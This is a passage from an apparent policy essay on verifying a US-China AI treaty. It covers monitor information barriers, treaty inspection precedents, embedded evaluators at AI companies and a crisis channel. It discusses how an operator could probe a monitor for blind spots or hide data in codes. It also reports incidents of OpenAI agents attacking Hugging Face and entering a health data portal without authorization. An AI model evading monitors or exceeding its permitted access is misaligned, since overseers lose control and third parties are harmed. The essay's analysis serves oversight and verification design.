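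*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight leading models that had been told to protect a secret number, to see whether it could be worked out from their answers to unrelated questions. Some models resisted much better than others. But the method recovered whole Social Security numbers from an AI agent resembling a commercial one, so an instruction to keep a secret is clearly not an information barrier.

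Restricting the monitor to yes-or-no answers limits how much information can leak. One answer a day carries at most one bit, or 365 bits a year, about 46 characters of ordinary text. If the monitor gave a separate answer for each of 10 million exchanges a day, the answers could carry 10 million bits a day, enough for a long novel. If it could flag at most ten of those exchanges and the verifier learned which ones, the limit would be about 211 bits a day, or 26 characters.

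Even a few bits can be valuable if the verifier chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million, and an enemy could learn from a single answer whether a submarine fleet was ready to sail. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the question in advance and prevent either side from changing it.

The verifier could also have trained the monitor to answer "yes" when it reads something else of interest, such as a report of a missile shortage. But an honest operator knows that it isn't breaking the agreement, so it would recognise the "yes" as a false alarm and could investigate. The verifier can't recognise a false "no" in the same way, because it doesn't know what is in the records. A few deliberate false alarms would be harder to notice, though, if ordinary ones were common.

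Information can also leak gradually without anyone intending it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a procedure in which AI systems argue and cross-examine each other before a judge. It finds that even accurate transcripts can disclose a great deal over time, and that the decision to stop early can disclose something too. If a monitor regularly failed to finish its work at one laboratory, those failures could also disclose something. To avoid this, the enclave could send its answer at a fixed time, and both governments could investigate any failure.

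A government can prove that a model leaks by finding one prompt that makes it leak, but to prove that the model is safe, it must show that no prompt can make it leak more than an agreed amount. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) treats these as separate problems, and its tests measure how many leaks a limited search misses. Since a limited search can't rule out every leak from a complicated model, it is safer to have a simple program restrict what the model can send out.

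### Filterability

Daley calls for filterability, which means that the inspected state could check for itself that the monitoring system disclosed only whether it was complying with the agreement. A technical body would first specify the attacks to defend against and what each monitoring device could reveal beyond that answer. It would then test what a rival could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other information. It would also limit how long anyone kept the data and give the inspected state records it could audit. Daley cites recent work that found a way to measure and reduce disclosure in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this doesn't establish filterability for a whole agreement.

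Shiina and colleagues have built part of what he asks for. Their system, CORDE, lets a user's data leave an enclave only after recording exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. The user can read this log later, and CORDE makes it hard to hide or alter an entry without the user noticing. It also prevents the provider from keeping two logs and showing the user the cleaner one. On a set of tasks in which an AI agent often contacted outside services, logging added only 0.44 percent to the time taken.

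Under a treaty, the operator could use such a log to check every answer the monitor sent to the verifier. But the log wouldn't show whether a disclosure was acceptable. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could hide information in a code the user didn't recognise. They assume it won't, because the record would remain and could damage the company's reputation if someone later broke the code. An intelligence agency might be willing to take that risk, and if the operator discovered the code a year later, the agency would already have the secret.

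No log could prevent the verifier from combining permitted answers with other intelligence, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. An operator would have to decide whether the benefits of an agreement were worth the leakage.

### Who should supply the monitor?

The two governments could each supply a monitor to read the other's records, build one together, or ask a third party to supply one. The table compares these choices, assuming that the monitor runs in an enclave and can output only yes or no.

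| Who supplies the monitor | Can the verifier believe the answer? | Can the operator believe that nothing else gets out? |
|---|---|---|
| Each verifier supplies its own | Yes, if the operator can't alter the monitor or learn its weaknesses | Only if the operator controls the exit |
| Both build it together | Only if neither could plant a blind spot or exploit what it learned | More easily, because both know the design |
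| A third party | Only if the rival has no influence over the third party | Only if the verifier has no influence over it either |

If each government used its own monitor to check the other's data centers, neither would have to worry that its rival had built blind spots into the monitor. The 1987 missile treaty worked similarly, with Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah and American inspectors in Russia (AMC Insights, 2026). A government could instead monitor its own data centers and report the results, which would protect its secrets but give its rival little reason to believe a clean report.

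The disadvantage is that the operator would want to examine the verifier's monitor before letting it in. If the operator had a full copy, it could test millions of disguises in private until it found one that fooled the monitor. Shumailov and colleagues warn about this risk with public models. The verifier would therefore want to keep its model secret, as Google did in the trial with AVERI. The operator might accept a model it couldn't examine if the only exit could carry no more than a single bit. The verifier would then need to be sure that the operator's engineers couldn't extract the model from a machine in their own building, which brings back the unsolved problem of tampering.

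A jointly built monitor would avoid the argument over who could inspect it, since both governments would know how it worked. But both would also know its weaknesses, and each could run its own copy to look for more. They would have to agree on the training examples too. To train the monitor to recognise work on biological weapons, for instance, each government might have to show the other some of what it knew about them. If they left out the most sensitive examples, the monitor might miss the most serious violations.

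Building it together could also take a long time. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. It made progress before governments had agreed on a treaty, but twenty years is far too long for AI. Daley proposes short rounds of testing. The two countries could begin with separate exercises and compare what their systems detected, what they leaked and how quickly they gave warning.

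If a third party ran the monitor, the two governments would not have to rely directly on each other. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host that both sides trust to run the model fairly, but they note that there is no established standard for choosing one. Each government would suspect that its rival had recruited someone on the host's staff. The host would also need hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues observe that the companies that dominate the AI chip supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States. China might see a neutral country with American chips as much less neutral. A single monitor would also leave a cheater with only one model to defeat. If each government supplied its own monitor, the two might miss different things, though their errors would probably overlap.

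The most promising arrangement seems to be for each verifier to supply its own monitor and each operator to control what the monitor sends out. The verifier would then worry less about hard-to-find planted blind spots, and the operator could check every answer that left the building. A third party could guard the room without having to build the monitor. The two governments could start with commercial data centers, where a leak would do less harm than in a military laboratory. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones.

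## Who would run the monitor and act on its alarms

Even if both governments trusted a monitor, somebody would still have to act on its alarms. OpenAI's security tools flagged its agents' unusual network activity on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. Those staff did not want an attack to succeed, but under an agreement between rivals, the government accused of cheating would be one of those responding to the alarm.

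### Who inspected in past treaties

Past treaties have used three kinds of inspectors. In the *party-on-party* model, states inspect each other. In the *agreement-established* model, the treaty creates an organisation to inspect them, and in the *delegated* model, the parties use an existing organisation's inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares these models using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries used party-on-party inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

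One argument for using a neutral organisation is that two countries can arrange to visit each other, but a hundred would find it very hard to coordinate all the visits. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The percentages describe what states agreed to, not how well the inspections worked. Still, they suggest that an agreement between the United States and China would probably begin with each country inspecting the other. The joint secretariat Daley proposes for such an agreement would be unusual.

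In the database, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and other national sensors come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. An AI agreement could include similar clauses, such as a ban on disguising a data center's cooling equipment.

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and her or his co-authors recommend a new inspectorate with three layers.

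The monitor would continuously track power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit sites where something looked wrong or where a member state asked for a visit, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state making an accusation. The automatic trigger is meant to address a past problem, which is that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator.

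This inspectorate would be better at finding secret training runs than at finding misuse. It might also struggle to hire engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate without enough engineers would have to rely more on AI.

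### From alarm to response

If an American monitor in a Chinese commercial data center reported a large undeclared training run on day 20 of the 90-day run, the two governments would have 70 days to stop it.

In Daley's design, the joint secretariat would first check an alarm by comparing it with chip inventories and other evidence. It could also run a second monitor or repeat part of the job. The operator could stall by reporting a fault in the equipment and asking for time to examine it. The secretariat couldn't ignore the report, because the fault might be real. The two governments could limit the delay by agreeing on the second test and its deadline before any alarm went off.

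If the second check also points to a violation, the secretariat would ask for *managed access*, in which inspectors see enough to settle the question while the host conceals unrelated secrets. China would control entry to the building, and could say that the building also did military work, offer a visit next month, or show inspectors the chips but not the code. The agreement could count a refusal as a breach after, say, ten days. An honest government might then have to choose between exposing a real secret and accepting a penalty, so it would need to keep military work out of the buildings covered by the agreement.

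The accuser might stall too. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post, says the first AI dialogue after the May summit became part of the trade talks between Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. A negotiator seeking a tariff deal with China might hesitate to accuse it of cheating on AI. An automatic trigger for inspections would help.

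Next, somebody has to decide whether the run broke the agreement. A joint commission could deadlock if each side had a veto. A panel with neutral members could break the tie, but the two governments would have to agree on who was neutral. If each government decided for itself, neither would have to accept the other's verdict. For example, China might admit the run took place but claim it was several smaller runs, each below the limit.

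Good evidence doesn't always settle such an argument. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said it violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, while the Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

The last step is the penalty. Daley suggests penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Trade penalties would also hurt companies in the country that imposed them, and those companies would lobby against the penalties. Fixing the penalties in advance would leave less room for lobbying, but a false alarm would then do more harm.

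If the check took five days, getting access took ten and the decision took 15, the response would come on day 50, with 40 days of the run still to go. If China stretched each step to 25 days, the response would come on day 95, after the model was finished. The delays would make the alarm useless as a warning, though none of them would prove that China was cheating.

### How much doubt is acceptable

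Better technology can reduce doubt about whether a state has broken an agreement, but governments still have to decide how much doubt they can accept. This was part of the 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

Seismologists couldn't settle whether three or seven inspections a year were enough. Suppose their instruments recorded 50 tremors a year that might have been either earthquakes or bombs, and inspectors visited a random selection. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 50 and 81 percent. A government that feared a single test would consider even seven inspections far too few, while one that feared only a long series might accept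 either number. Which fear is more reasonable depends on what a country could gain from one test or from ten, and on how much risk its rival is willing to take.

Nobody was sure how practical it would be to muffle a nuclear test in an underground cavity, because that depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley describes it, shows how both sides of the American debate over a test ban used this uncertainty. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how difficult the deception would be and what the cheat would risk. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

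Daley expects the same argument over AI. Some demands for better monitoring would address real weaknesses, while others would be "killer amendments", conditions meant to block the agreement. To make the two easier to tell apart, he wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before governments commit to a position. The experts would agree on the scenarios in advance, disclose their funding, have others repeat the tests, and report the remaining uncertainty. A panel could review the secret parts, but this would help only if the governments could find one they both trusted.

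They would also have to decide how certain to be before imposing each penalty. An 80 percent chance of a violation might be enough to justify another inspection but not trade sanctions. Requiring near certainty for everything would protect honest states from false accusations, but it would give cheating states more time.

### Should an alarm ever trigger a response by itself?

Early on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high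 clouds.

People often cite Petrov's decision as a reason to keep a person involved, but he could question the warning because he knew more than the fact that an alarm had gone off. If he had seen only a red lamp, he would have had much less reason to doubt it. An AI monitor behind an information barrier would put an official in roughly that position, because the barrier hides the evidence that might reveal a mistake. The two governments should therefore agree on what other evidence the official could see after an alarm. This might include, for instance, the data center's power records or the number of separate jobs the monitor had flagged.

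A person can also be too slow, as when an AI agent is breaking into a computer. It makes sense to automate responses that are quick and easy to undo, such as saving the logs or pausing the job. If failing to pause a real violation does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, pausing is better whenever the alarm has more than about a 5 percent chance of being true. Sanctions and sabotage are much harder to undo, and a government rarely needs to begin either within seconds.

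Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI answers only part of this question. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent doesn't explain which military actions count as "major". A covert cyberattack on a rival's data center might not count, though under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it could be an early step towards missile strikes.

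### Evaluators inside AI companies

No international AI inspectorate exists, but two American companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

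Anthropic chose METR for this role. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can see much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or some details of the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require them to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have fewer rights; SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

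Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can still have other financial ties to the company. For example, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to be an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against this kind of commercial relationship.

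OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed |
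| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the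 relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These restrictions would matter even more between rival states, because a government running a secret program would leave the people who knew about it off the list of approved interviewees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. A treaty inspector would need the same right, so that nobody took a blocked inspection as evidence of compliance.

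Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Evaluators can publish their findings, but the company doesn't have to act on them. Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic had published METR's terms, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the program may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in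 their decisions.

A bad report could still embarrass a company or give a regulator useful evidence. Governments can also sue a company, as California did in November when it alleged that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither the United States nor China could take the other to a court with comparable power.

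### The White House accord and tests between competitors

The White House accord of September 29, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American AI companies signed, has the same weakness. It encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the company chooses the evaluator and negotiates what the evaluator may see. Formosa Deportiva notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore a finding without breaking the law.

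OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the assessments fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. A company may therefore be able to satisfy the accord while showing outsiders much less than it shows its own staff. That would give China little reason to trust American companies, even if all of them kept to the accord.

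In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, and both published the results. This resembles party-on-party inspection. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them, though it also has a motive to exaggerate them. In this case, though, each company chose its own testers and tested the other's finished models without inspecting how they had been trained. Neither company had to change anything because of the results.

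### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would connect the two governments directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to 최, officials hoped to settle a basic framework for handling crises before the Shenzhen summit and work out the details later. They were also considering a permanent body that would include researchers and industry. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the summit, he didn't explain how any of this would work.

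Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might not know there was anything to warn the other about. If the health data portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June had been Chinese rather than Australian, even a well-staffed channel could have carried no warning for weeks.

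The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American agent copied files from a Chinese ministry without damaging anything, Triolo's rule would require a warning but Chan's probably wouldn't.

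A low reporting threshold could produce a lot of messages, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to contact about its agents. But with a high threshold, one government might discover an unreported minor intrusion and mistake it for spying. Technical staff could instead exchange reports of minor incidents and alert political leaders only to serious ones. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

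The government receiving a warning would also need a reason to believe it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, observed that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it would be unclear how one government could convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had escaped its control. A claim of lost control would be more convincing if the government stopped the agents and sent records that helped the victim find and remove them, but those records might reveal methods of attack that it wanted to keep secret. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

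Even with good staff and clear rules, this channel would be more useful for accidents than for cheating. Bessent described it as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents, and a government running a secret AI program has no reason to report itself. A monitor's alarm would be useful only if the accuser could send it to the accused, with a deadline for a reply and an agreed right to inspect if the reply wasn't good enough.
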